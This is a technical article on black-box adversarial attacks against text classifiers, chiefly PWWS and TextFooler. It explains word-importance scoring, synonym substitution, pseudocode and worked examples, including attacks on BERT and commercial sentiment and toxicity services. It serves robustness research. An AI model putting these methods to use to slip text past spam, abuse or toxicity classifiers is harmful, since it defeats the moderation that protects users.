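# Greedy word-importance ranking attacks on text classifiers: PWWS and TextFooler

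## The problem these attacks solve and where they came from

A greedy word-importance ranking attack is a procedure that makes a text classifier mislabel a text by swapping a few of its words for near-synonyms. The procedure gives each word a number for how much it matters to the classifier's prediction, then replaces words in that order, most important first, until the predicted label changes. It is greedy in the computer scientist's sense: at each word it takes the swap that looks best at that moment and never goes back to undo one. The two best-known examples both appeared in 2019. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, and Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

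Text classifiers filter spam, flag abusive comments and sort reviews, so an easy way to fool them is a security problem. Researchers also use these attacks to test how robust classifiers are. If swapping a few words for near-synonyms reverses a classifier's label for a film review, the classifier was relying on something other than the review's meaning.

### Classifiers and the texts that fool them

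A text classifier takes a text, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and predicts the most probable label. In sentiment classification, the texts are often reviews and the labels are "positive" and "negative". In textual entailment, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction, and neutral (the premise leaves the hypothesis open). For example, the premise might describe two boys in soccer uniforms, and the hypothesis might say that the boys are in band uniforms. The target model is the classifier under attack, and a query is one input sent to it.

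Most of the early experiments use three kinds of target model. WordCNN is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over runs of neighbouring words (three, four or five in Jin and colleagues' version) and classifies by the strongest responses. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and carries a running memory from each to the next. BERT is a larger network that its developers trained on a great deal of unlabelled text; the version Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters. It can then be fine-tuned, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of one task.

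WordCNN and the LSTM both start by turning each word into a list of numbers called its embedding. They have embeddings only for a fixed vocabulary, and every word outside it gets the embedding of a single "unknown" token.

An adversarial text is an altered version of a text that the target model classified correctly. The prediction changes, while the meaning, and with it the correct label, should not. Jin and colleagues write this as two conditions on the altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$:

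$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the target model, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar the two texts are, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The attacker can check the first condition with one query. The second only approximates sameness of meaning, because nobody has a formula for it. TextFooler computes $\mathrm{Sim}$ with another neural network. Attacks therefore use constraints, which are rules that each substitute (a word proposed in place of an original one) or the altered text must pass.

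TextFooler attacked an LSTM sentiment classifier by altering the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The LSTM's label changed from negative to positive, though most readers would still take the new sentence as criticism.

### What the attacker can see

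PWWS and TextFooler work in the black-box setting. The attacker can send any text to the target model and get back the label probabilities, but cannot see its weights or gradients (the derivatives that show how the output responds to small changes in the input). Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) proposed an earlier black-box attack in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. They gave a real example of this setting, Google's Perspective API, which is a toxicity classifier on a cloud server that outsiders can query but not inspect.

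Deleting one word from a long review seldom changes the label, so an attacker who saw only labels would learn nothing from most single-word trials. With access to probabilities, the attacker can tell that a word affected the prediction if deleting it lowers the true label's probability from, say, 0.97 to 0.81.

In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the model's gradients. This is a large advantage with images, because the attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's loss and still have an image. Gradients are harder to use on text because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a shifted word embedding is hard to map back to a real word.

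### Why trying every combination fails

Without gradients, the obvious plan is to try every combination of substitutes. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the count that rules this out in *Searching for a Search Method*. Suppose a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes. Each word can stay as it is or become one of its $T$ substitutes, which makes $T+1$ options per word and $(T+1)^W$ combinations. One of these is the original text, so the number of altered texts is

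$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

A one-sentence film review with $W = 20$ words and $T = 10$ substitutes per word has $11^{20} - 1$ altered versions, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 21 billion years. For a review of 215 words, the average length in the IMDB collection of film reviews, the number of altered versions has 224 digits. Constraints shrink the search space, which is the set of altered texts that the substitutes and constraints allow for one input. But even if only half of the twenty words had substitutes, about 26 billion altered texts would remain.

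The ranking attacks give up on finding the best altered text and settle for one that works. They share a two-stage template:

```
score each word by its effect on the true label's probability
sort the words, highest score first
for each word in that order:
    replace it with the allowed substitute that lowers that probability most
    if the predicted label has changed: stop (success)
stop (failure)
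```

The number in the first line is the word's importance score, and the sorted list is the importance ranking. For the 20-word review, the attack needs one query for the original text, 20 to score the words and at most 200 to try ten substitutes for each word, for a maximum of 221. The ranking can become inaccurate because the attacker measures each score with all the other words in place, then keeps using it after changing some of them.

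### From explaining classifiers to attacking them

The scoring stage began as a tool for explanation. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability the network assigned to the correct label. For a bidirectional LSTM that classified film reviews, "masterpiece" ranked highest, followed by "sweetest" and "dreadful". They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the label. Finding it exactly requires checking every combination, so they trained a second model to choose the deletions, rewarding it for flipping the label with as few as possible. They noted in a footnote that this was close to generating adversarial examples. It differs because removing a review's key words may change the opinion it expresses, in which case a changed label is not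 an error.

Samanta and Mehta (2017) turned the ranking into an attack in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*. Like PWWS and TextFooler after it, their algorithm ranks words by their contribution to the label, then changes them one at a time until the label flips. It can remove an adverb, insert one before an adjective, or replace a word from a pool of candidates. These candidates are synonyms, typos that happen to be real words ("god" for "good"), and keywords that mark the opposite label across the whole collection but not within the reviewed film's genre. To save time on long texts, they estimated each word's contribution from gradients, which makes the faster version a white-box attack.

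Much of the attack's effect came from the genre keywords in its pool of candidate words. On IMDB reviews, the attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.5% to 32.6% with these keywords, but only to 57.3% without them. Some candidates in the pool also changed the meaning of the text. One published example turns "a real winner" into "a real whiner", which arguably expresses a different opinion.

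DeepWordBug, which Gao and colleagues released in January 2018, uses no gradients. It scores words only by querying the target model, for instance with a word replaced by the unknown token, and then changes a letter or two in the top-ranked words. The misspelt word is almost always outside the model's vocabulary, so the model receives the unknown token instead of "heart", while a person can still easily read "herat". With a budget of 30 character edits, the best scoring rule reduced an LSTM's accuracy by 68% on average over eight datasets, compared with 7% when the words to misspell were chosen at random. This is strong early evidence that the choice of words matters, but Ren and colleagues note that a spell checker in front of the classifier can easily remove the edits.

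Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) focused instead on preserving meaning in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*. They drew substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together. Ordinary embeddings can put "better" next to "worst" because they appear in similar contexts. They also required the altered text to stay close to the original in its average word vector and, except on the spam task, to be about as probable under a language model. On Yelp reviews, the attack cut an LSTM's accuracy from 95.3% to 24.0%, while human accuracy on a sample of 100 fell only from 93% to 87%.

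This attack tries every substitute at every word before each change, without ranking the words. TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, therefore implements it as plain greedy search. For the 20-word review, each change takes up to 200 queries, whereas a ranking attack needs ten per change once it has scored the words.

In May 2018, Yang, Chen and colleagues formalized the two stages in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*. Their Greedy Attack masks each of a text's $d$ words in turn, keeps the $k$ words whose masking does the most damage, and then queries the target model to find the best replacement for each. This takes on the order of $d + k \cdot |\mathbb{W}'|$ queries, where $|\mathbb{W}'|$ is the number of candidate replacements. In their experiments on word-based models, the candidates were the 500 most frequent words, regardless of meaning. They mentioned linguistic constraints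 as optional, so their results are much more evidence about how well the search works than about whether synonyms alone can fool a classifier.

By December 2018, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) had combined most of the parts in one system. Its black-box version picks out the most important sentences and ranks their words by how far the true label's probability falls when each word is deleted. For each word, it tries four character-level edits and a swap for one of the word's five nearest neighbours in embedding space. It keeps the most damaging edit, as long as a sentence-similarity score stays above 0.8. On IMDB reviews, TextBugger succeeded in 100% of its attacks on the commercial sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, changing 1.2% and 5.7% of the words respectively.

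PWWS and TextFooler keep the ranking from earlier attacks but replace whole words with other real words instead of introducing typos, so a spell checker has nothing to catch. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and ranks words partly by how much each one's best substitute lowers the classifier's probability for the correct class. TextFooler returns to counter-fitted vectors and adds checks on part of speech and sentence similarity. Jin and colleagues also ran it against BERT, which they say almost nobody had attacked on text classification before.

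### How researchers measure an attack

After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the target model still classifies correctly once the attacker has run the attack on them. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version. The first converts into the second if the original accuracy is known:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{after-attack accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

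On MR, a collection of film reviews about one sentence long, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT got 860 right before the attack and 115 after it. The attack flipped 745 of the 860, a success rate of 86.6%, which excludes the 140 reviews BERT already got wrong. The same formula reproduces the 95.8% success rate that Jin and colleagues report for InferSent, an entailment model whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions.

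Papers from this period report falls in accuracy in different ways. Ren and colleagues report that PWWS reduced accuracy on IMDB by 81.05%, but this is a drop in percentage points, from 86.55% to 5.50%, and the success rate is 93.6%. Gao and colleagues' 68% is a fall relative to the original accuracy, which is much closer to a success rate.

The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack replaced. In the BERT example it was 16.7%, or a little over three words in a 20-word review. Papers usually also report the average number of queries as a measure of the attack's efficiency.

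These numbers don't measure whether the altered text kept its meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" would count as a success if the constraints allowed it, so some papers add ratings by human judges. For the same reason, Yoo and colleagues warn against comparing success rates between attacks with different constraints. Looser constraints leave more altered texts to choose from, so the success rate can rise even if the search is no better.

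## Scoring a word by removing or masking it

A black-box attacker can score a word's importance only by altering the text and querying the target model again, and the simplest alteration is to take the word out. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability that the target model gives to the true label $Y$ of the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus i}$ be the same text without its $i$-th word. The deletion score of that word is

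$$D_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Researchers who work on explaining classifiers call this the leave-one-out method. The attacker can instead keep the word's place in the text and fill it with the unknown token, which gives the unknown-token score:

$$U_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{i \to \text{unk}})$$

PWWS uses the unknown-token score under the name "word saliency".

In this invented example, the review is "a slow but superb film", its true label is positive, and the target model gives that label a probability of 0.90.

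| Word | Probability after deletion | Deletion score | Probability after masking | Unknown-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| but | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| superb | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| film | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Both scores rank "superb" first and "slow" last, but they differ on "but" and "film". Deleting a word pushes its neighbours together, so a WordCNN filter that spans three words now covers "slow but film", which was not in the review. Masking keeps every other word in place but adds a token with its own embedding.

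The score of "slow" is negative because the model becomes more confident in the true label without it. Li and colleagues used cases like this for error analysis, since an erasure that improves a decision points to something the network was wrong to rely on. A ranking attack tries such words last.

### TextFooler's extra term for a flipped label

TextFooler's score has an additional part. If deleting the word changes the predicted label from $Y$ to some other label $\bar{Y}$, Jin and colleagues add the amount by which the new label's probability rises:

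$$I_i = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

If the label stays the same, the score is $D_i$. In the example, deleting "superb" lowers the positive label's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the negative label's from 0.1 to 0.7, so the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With only two labels, one gains exactly the probability the other loses, so the extra term doubles the score of every word whose deletion flips the label.

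This doubling never changes the order of the words in a two-label task. Deleting a word flips the label when it pushes the true label's probability below 0.5. For a review that starts at 0.90, that means a deletion score above 0.40. Every word that flips the label therefore already scores higher than every word that doesn't, and doubling these higher scores doesn't change the order.

The extra term can matter with three or more labels. Suppose an entailment model gives 0.60 to entailment (the true label), 0.30 to neutral and 0.10 to contradiction. Deleting one word changes these to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the prediction becomes neutral. Deleting a second word instead changes them to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the prediction remains entailment. By deletion score alone, the second word ranks higher, at 0.25 against 0.20. The extra term adds 0.15 to the first word's score, so it ranks first at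 0.35. This ranking seems sensible because the attacker needs the model to predict a wrong label, and lowering the true label's probability isn't enough if it is still the highest.

### Does TextFooler delete the word or mask it?

Jin and colleagues define their score by deleting the word, and Yoo and colleagues describe TextFooler the same way. But the code that Jin and colleagues released masks the word instead. A GitHub user pointed out that the line that builds the altered texts replaces the word with an out-of-vocabulary marker. The person who replied, apparently one of the authors, didn't dispute this and said they had tested both methods and found that the difference "is not obvious", but gave no figures. If the released code produced the published results, those results come from masking.

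The user also objected that the marker would be split into four tokens, which might affect how the model processes the rest of the text. The reply was that the marker is in the vocabulary. Both could be right about different target models, because a WordCNN or LSTM can have an entry for the marker, whereas BERT has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces and splits any string not in it.

TextAttack follows TextFooler's code. It describes its ranking search with the "unk" setting as a reimplementation of TextFooler's, and it offers deletion as a separate setting. It also omits the extra term for flipped labels, so its ranking can differ from that of the published formula on entailment or news-topic tasks even when the masked probabilities are identical. The omission makes no difference on two-label sentiment tasks.

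### DeepWordBug's four scores

Gao and colleagues had already used the unknown-token score in DeepWordBug, where they call it the Replace-1 score. It suits their attack, which misspells words, unusually well because a word-level model receives the unknown token in place of almost any misspelt word. The score therefore nearly always equals the damage that misspelling the word would do, at least for the first word the attacker changes. It may not equal the damage done by swapping in a synonym.

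Their other scores use only part of the text. They reasoned that with a recurrent network such as an LSTM, an attacker could measure how much the prediction moves when each word arrives. The temporal head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text just before it:

$$H_i = F_Y(x_1, \ldots, x_i) - F_Y(x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score of "favorite" is the probability for "This is definitely my favorite" minus the probability for "This is definitely my". This ignores everything that comes afterwards, so Gao and colleagues also define a temporal tail score, which starts from the word and runs to the end:

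$$T_i = F_Y(x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F_Y(x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n)$$

For "favorite", $T_i$ is the probability for "favorite restaurant" minus the probability for "restaurant". The combined score is $H_i + \lambda T_i$, where the attacker chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Scores based on partial texts can be misleading. For example, the true label of "The film is anything but brilliant" is negative. The tail score of "brilliant" compares that word alone with an empty text. Because the word alone looks like praise, its tail score is strongly negative, even though it contributes to the criticism in the full sentence.

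Gao and colleagues note that a single pass through a recurrent network gives the head score of every word. But this requires access to the network's output after each word, and an online service usually returns one answer per text. OpenAttack, another open-source library of text attacks, sends the text up to each word as a separate query, so a head score takes as many queries as a deletion score, and the combined score takes about twice as many.

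OpenAttack's version also differs from the original by taking the absolute value of each change, so it no longer distinguishes words that support the true label from words that count against it. The published code then appears to sort these values from smallest to largest, which would make the attack start with the least influential words. The sort order is worth checking before using the library to compare head and tail scores.

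### When the attacker can see gradients

An attacker with access to the model's weights can score the whole text at once. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every word's embedding, whereas a 215-word review takes 215 queries to score by deletion. Yoo and colleagues use the size of that gradient as the word's score:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the word and $L$ is the model's loss. When a model splits the word into pieces, the method averages over the pieces. TextAttack implements the same idea and measures the gradient's size by adding up the absolute values of its components.

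In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead take the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, $e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F_Y$. This estimates how far the probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the model's output changes linearly. They report that this estimate selected the same words for removal as testing every deletion.

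The two gradient scores can disagree. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient of the probability there is (0.1, 0.2). The dot product is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the estimated effect of removing the word is zero. Yet the gradient's components add up to 0.3, because small moves in other directions would still change the output. The size of a gradient measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in the embedding, but swapping one word for another rarely changes the embedding by a small amount.

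Gao and colleagues found that DeepWordBug worked less well when it ranked words by gradient size than when it used their query-based scores, and they concluded that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. This casts doubt on Jin and colleagues' claim that selecting important words is "trivial" once the attacker has gradients. However, the comparison favours the unknown-token score, because misspelling a word has almost the same effect as masking it.

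### Two words that do the same job

All of these scores give each word a single number, which can hide how words depend on one another. In another example with invented probabilities, the target model gives "a superb brilliant film" a 0.97 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.95, and deleting "brilliant" lowers it to 0.94, because the remaining adjective is enough. Deleting both lowers it to 0.52, a drop of 0.45, but the words' individual deletion scores are only 0.02 and 0.03. If deleting "film" lowers the probability by 0.04, the attack will visit "film" first.

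In a long review, dozens of unimportant words might score above 0.03. The attack works down the whole list, so it would still reach the two adjectives, but only after using queries on other words and probably replacing some of them. Those replacements would raise the perturbation rate and move the text further from the original.

DeepWordBug's partial texts happen to help in this example. The table continues it, with $\lambda = 1$ and a probability of 0.50 for an empty text.

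| Word | Deletion score | Head score | Tail score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| superb | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| brilliant | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| film | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The left-to-right score is high for "superb" and the right-to-left score is high for "brilliant", because each is the first strong adjective read in that direction. The combined score therefore ranks both adjectives well above "film". With three such adjectives in a row, though, the middle one would score low in both directions.

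Redundancy also makes a ranking go out of date. Once the attacker has weakened "superb", the prediction depends on "brilliant", and a fresh deletion score for "brilliant" would be far above 0.03. Feng and colleagues show how abruptly scores can change in a question-answering model. They repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", and a single deletion turned "advertisement" from the most important remaining word into the least important. This is one example picked for illustration, and deleting a word is a harsher change than swapping in a synonym, so we can't infer from it how often a ranking fails during an attack.

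*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) provides broader evidence. It compares methods for finding the sets of words whose removal most reduces a BERT model's confidence, allowing each method the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. One method, LIME, masks many random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results, giving each word one weight. Another, a local search, tests whole sets of words and keeps changing them as long as the result improves.

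The local search beat LIME on all five datasets in the main comparison, by margins of 0.2 to 20.8 points. LIME beat random choice of sets on three of the five. These results suggest that scoring each word separately can help choose which words to remove together, but that on some tasks it does much worse than the search.

### Scores that partly measure oddness

Removing or masking a word produces text unlike the target model's training data. Neural networks tend to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so some of the fall in probability may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of the word.

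In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) examined a sentiment classifier that assigned a probability of 0.979 to the correct label of "It's also, clearly, great fun." When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. The comma's importance score is therefore 0.089, higher than that of any word in the first example above except "superb".

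Their remedy is to fill the gap with real words. BERT's original training task was to guess hidden words from their context, so it can supply a probability for each candidate $\tilde{x}$ in the gap. Kim and colleagues query the target model with the candidates and average the results, weighting each one by how likely BERT considers it:

$$F_Y(X_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{\tilde{x}} F_Y(X_{i \to \tilde{x}}) \cdot p(\tilde{x} \mid X_{\setminus i})$$

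Replacing that comma with "not" would cut the correct label's probability to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average.

Across 500 texts, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received an average score of 0.175 from blanking and 0.053 from this averaging method. These scores are differences in log-odds, so they aren't comparable with the probabilities in the tables above. Words without sentiment should score close to zero, so this is good evidence that blanking inflates the scores of unimportant words.

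Kim and colleagues also tested the unknown token. They replaced the top-ranked words one by one and measured the area under the curve of the falling probability, where a smaller area means a better ranking. Blanking scored 0.528, the unknown token 0.517 and averaging 0.497. The gaps are small, and the test probably favoured averaging because it drew its replacement words from BERT, as averaging does.

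This method takes too many queries to be practical for an attacker. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so a full average would take over 30,000 queries for each word. Kim and colleagues skip the candidates to which BERT assigns very low probability, but even a few dozen queries per word would be more than an attacker needs to try the synonyms directly.

Hase and colleagues question whether averaging makes the altered texts less strange. They removed random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) in five ways and measured each model's accuracy. They took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were stranger to the model. The mask token and a method that hides words inside the network caused the smallest falls. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than hiding them. Averaging over BERT's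 guesses regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at once, whereas Kim and colleagues stopped their test at 20% because BERT's guesses get worse as the context disappears. A plausible replacement can also change the meaning of the sentence, and a different prediction is then no sign that the input is strange. Kim and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to scoring one word at a time.

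Hase and colleagues also retrained BERT with a partly hidden copy of every training text, so that incomplete inputs would resemble its training data. Retraining lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they then used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for the ordinary model and 31.6 for the retrained one. Because these are two different models, the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of oddness, but it suggests that oddness can account for a large part of a score.

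They worry that people misread such scores as explanations. If the mask token never appeared in a model's training data, the model's response to it depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. They concede, though, that for a given trained model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the change in the prediction.

An attacker needs the scores only to decide which words to try first. If the strangeness of the altered text raised every score equally, the order wouldn't change. But as the comma example shows, blanking one token can affect the model's output more than blanking another for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the attack may waste effort on words it can't exploit.

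### Important words with no useful substitute

Deleting a word can affect the classifier's output very differently from replacing it with a near-synonym, which is what the attacker does in the final text.

Deleting a word measures how much the model's prediction depends on it, but the effect of replacing it depends on how differently the model treats two words with similar meanings. In "a slow but superb film", for example, deleting "superb" cuts the positive label's probability from 0.90 to 0.30. If the constraints allow only "excellent", "splendid" and "magnificent" as replacements, the best of them might lower the probability only to 0.88, because the model has presumably learned from thousands of reviews that these are also words of praise. For a name such as "Spielberg", the attacker may find no synonym.

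The word ranked last can also be the best one to attack. "Slow" has a negative deletion score because the film sounds better without it, so the attack visits it last. Yet replacing it with "sluggish", a harsher version of the same complaint, could lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.70. The attack would already have used its first queries on "superb" for a gain of 0.02.

Masking and DeepWordBug's partial texts have the same weakness as deletion, because none of these scores depends on which substitutes are available. Measuring the effect of a swap requires querying the classifier with the substitute in place, which PWWS does before deciding the order in which to replace words.

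## PWWS: weighting each word by its best substitute

For each word, PWWS finds the substitute that most lowers the true label's probability. It then ranks the words by that drop, weighted by the unknown-token score.

### Where the substitutes come from

Ren and colleagues take all of a word's WordNet synonyms as candidates, plus one more if the word is a named entity. A named entity is usually a person, place or organisation, but in the paper's examples it can also be a number.

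To find the extra candidate, the attacker counts the named entities in a collection of labelled texts and picks the most frequent one of the same type, such as place or number, from texts outside the true class. Read literally, the paper's definition excludes any entity that appears in texts of the true class, but the attack seems to have been less strict in practice. It puts 7 into negative film reviews because 7 is the most frequent number in positive ones, yet 7 must also appear in some of the thousands of negative reviews in the training data.

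For this swap, the attacker needs black-box access to the target model and labelled texts similar to those the model handles. Such texts would be hard to get for many commercial classifiers.

*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) points out another limitation of WordNet, which is that its synonym sets don't depend on the surrounding text. The candidates therefore include synonyms for senses the writer didn't intend. In one of Ren and colleagues' published examples, the toy brand "My Little Pony" becomes "My Little Jigger", because "pony" and "jigger" are both names for a small measure of spirits.

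PWWS tries each candidate in the original text and keeps the most damaging one. If $L_i$ is the list of candidates for the $i$-th word, the chosen substitute and the fall it causes are

$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w' \in L_i} \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{i \to w'})\big)$$

$$\Delta P_i^* = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{i \to w_i^*})$$

For "slow" in "a slow but superb film", $w^*$ is "sluggish" if no other synonym lowers the true class's probability more, and $\Delta P^*$ is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

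### From two scores to one ranking

PWWS combines this fall with the word's saliency $S_i$, which is its name for the unknown-token score. The importance score is

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Larger numbers get larger weights. The full algorithm is:

```
for each word of the original text:
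    measure its saliency S
    list its WordNet synonyms, plus one entity if it is a named entity
    if the list is empty: skip this word
    save the substitute with the largest fall, ΔP*
sort the words by H = softmax(S) × ΔP*, highest first
for each word in that order:
    put its saved substitute into the text
    if the predicted label has changed: stop (success)
stop (failure)
```

The next table applies this to the same invented review. In this example, "a" and "but" have no substitutes, and the best synonym for "film" lowers the probability by 0.03.

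| Word | Saliency $S$ | Softmax weight | $\Delta P^*$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.04 | 0.166 | 0.20 | 0.0332 |
| superb | 0.52 | 0.291 | 0.02 | 0.0058 |
| film | 0.08 | 0.187 | 0.03 | 0.0056 |

Saliency alone would rank "superb" first and "slow" last. PWWS starts with "slow", the only word here with a damaging substitute.

The softmax matters here because it makes every weight positive. If the formula multiplied $\Delta P^*$ by the raw saliency, "slow" would score −0.04 × 0.20 = −0.008 and rank last again.

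### How little the saliency counts

The name "probability weighted word saliency" suggests that saliency is the main part of the score and the substitute's effect adjusts it. The formula works the other way round. Ren and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from dividing one word's score by another's. The softmax denominator is the same for both words, so it cancels:

$$\frac{H_i}{H_j} = e^{S_i - S_j} \cdot \frac{\Delta P_i^*}{\Delta P_j^*}$$

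Saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two saliencies can therefore differ by at most 2, which would limit the ratio of the weights to $e^2$, or about 7.4. The real limit is lower still. Both saliencies start from the same probability $F_Y(X)$, which drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

$$S_i - S_j = F_Y(X_{j \to \text{unk}}) - F_Y(X_{i \to \text{unk}})$$

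This is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and one word's weight can be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times another's. The weights differ that much only if masking one word reduces the true label's probability to zero and masking the other leaves it at one. The ratio of two $\Delta P^*$ values has no upper limit. For example, a substitute that lowers the probability by 0.30 has a $\Delta P^*$ a hundred times that of one that lowers it by 0.003.

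For example, suppose that "masterful" has a saliency of 0.40, but replacing it with its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.05. "Gritty" has a saliency of 0.05, and replacing it with "grainy" lowers the probability by 0.30. The softmax weight of "masterful" is $e^{0.35}$, or 1.42, times that of "gritty", but $\Delta P^*$ is 6 times as large for "gritty". "Gritty" therefore scores about 4.2 times as high and is replaced first, even though masking "masterful" has eight times the effect of masking "gritty".

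A word with a smaller $\Delta P^*$ is still replaced first if its saliency exceeds the other word's by more than the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger $\Delta P^*$ to the smaller.

| The other word's $\Delta P^*$ is larger by a factor of | Lead in saliency needed to go first |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| more than 2.72 | impossible |

In the first example, "superb" narrowly outranks "film" because its saliency is 0.44 higher, even though the $\Delta P^*$ of "film" is 1.5 times as large. Saliency gaps that wide are probably rare in long reviews, where masking one word usually changes the probability very little. A gap of less than 0.1 can change the order of two words only if their $\Delta P^*$ values are within about 10% of each other.

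So PWWS mostly ranks words by the damage their best substitutes do, with saliency deciding close cases. This makes sense for an attacker, since $\Delta P^*$ measures the effect of the swap the attack will make. But it also means the queries PWWS uses to measure saliency have little influence on the ranking. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with ranking by saliency alone and with plain word order, but not with ranking by $\Delta P^*$ alone, so we can't tell from their experiments how much saliency adds.

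An attacker could make saliency count for more by dividing every saliency by 0.1 before applying the softmax. The gap of 0.35 between "masterful" and "gritty" would become 3.5, and their weights would differ by a factor of 33, enough to put "masterful" first.

Leaving out the softmax would also change the order. Yoo and colleagues describe the PWWS ranking as the product of the two effects and don't mention a softmax. By that rule, "masterful" would score 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 and "gritty" would score 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, so "masterful" would come first. The difference is only in their description, because TextAttack, the library they used for their experiments, does apply the softmax.

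When every synonym of a word makes the classifier more confident in the true label, $\Delta P^*$ is negative. A larger saliency weight then makes $H$ more negative, which moves the word down the list instead of up. The published algorithm has no rule against such a swap, so an attack that gets far enough down the list will make it and may undo some of its earlier progress.

### Choosing every substitute in advance

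PWWS chooses each $w^*$ with all the other words in their original form, and doesn't change that choice as it swaps words. This saves queries, because the second stage needs only one query per word to check whether the label has changed.

The saved substitute may no longer be the best one by the time PWWS inserts it. Suppose a review contains "a brilliant film", and the classifier gives the review a 0.97 probability of being positive. Replacing "brilliant" with "glorious" lowers this to 0.93, and replacing it with "bright" lowers it to 0.95, so PWWS saves "glorious". The attack then replaces "film" with "picture". "A bright picture" could describe the lighting, so "bright" might now lower the probability to 0.60 and "glorious" only to 0.85, but PWWS still inserts "glorious".

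PWWS chooses each word's substitute using the original text. How often that choice stops being the best one after other swaps depends on how much the words interact. Let $p$ be the true label's probability, and suppose each swap changed its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a fixed amount, whatever the other words were. Because log-odds rise whenever $p$ rises, the substitute that lowered $p$ most in the original text would also lower it most after any number of other swaps, so choosing in advance would not weaken the attack. It becomes a disadvantage when the effect of one word depends on another, as it does with negation and set phrases.

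Fixing the substitutes also limits what the ranking can achieve. If the attack reaches the end of the list, it has replaced every word that has a substitute, so the final text is the same in any order. If that text fools the classifier, every order eventually succeeds. Otherwise, the attack can succeed only by reaching a partial set of replacements that fools the classifier. A good ranking can help it find such a set, but more reliably reduces the number of replacements needed, which leaves more of the original text intact.

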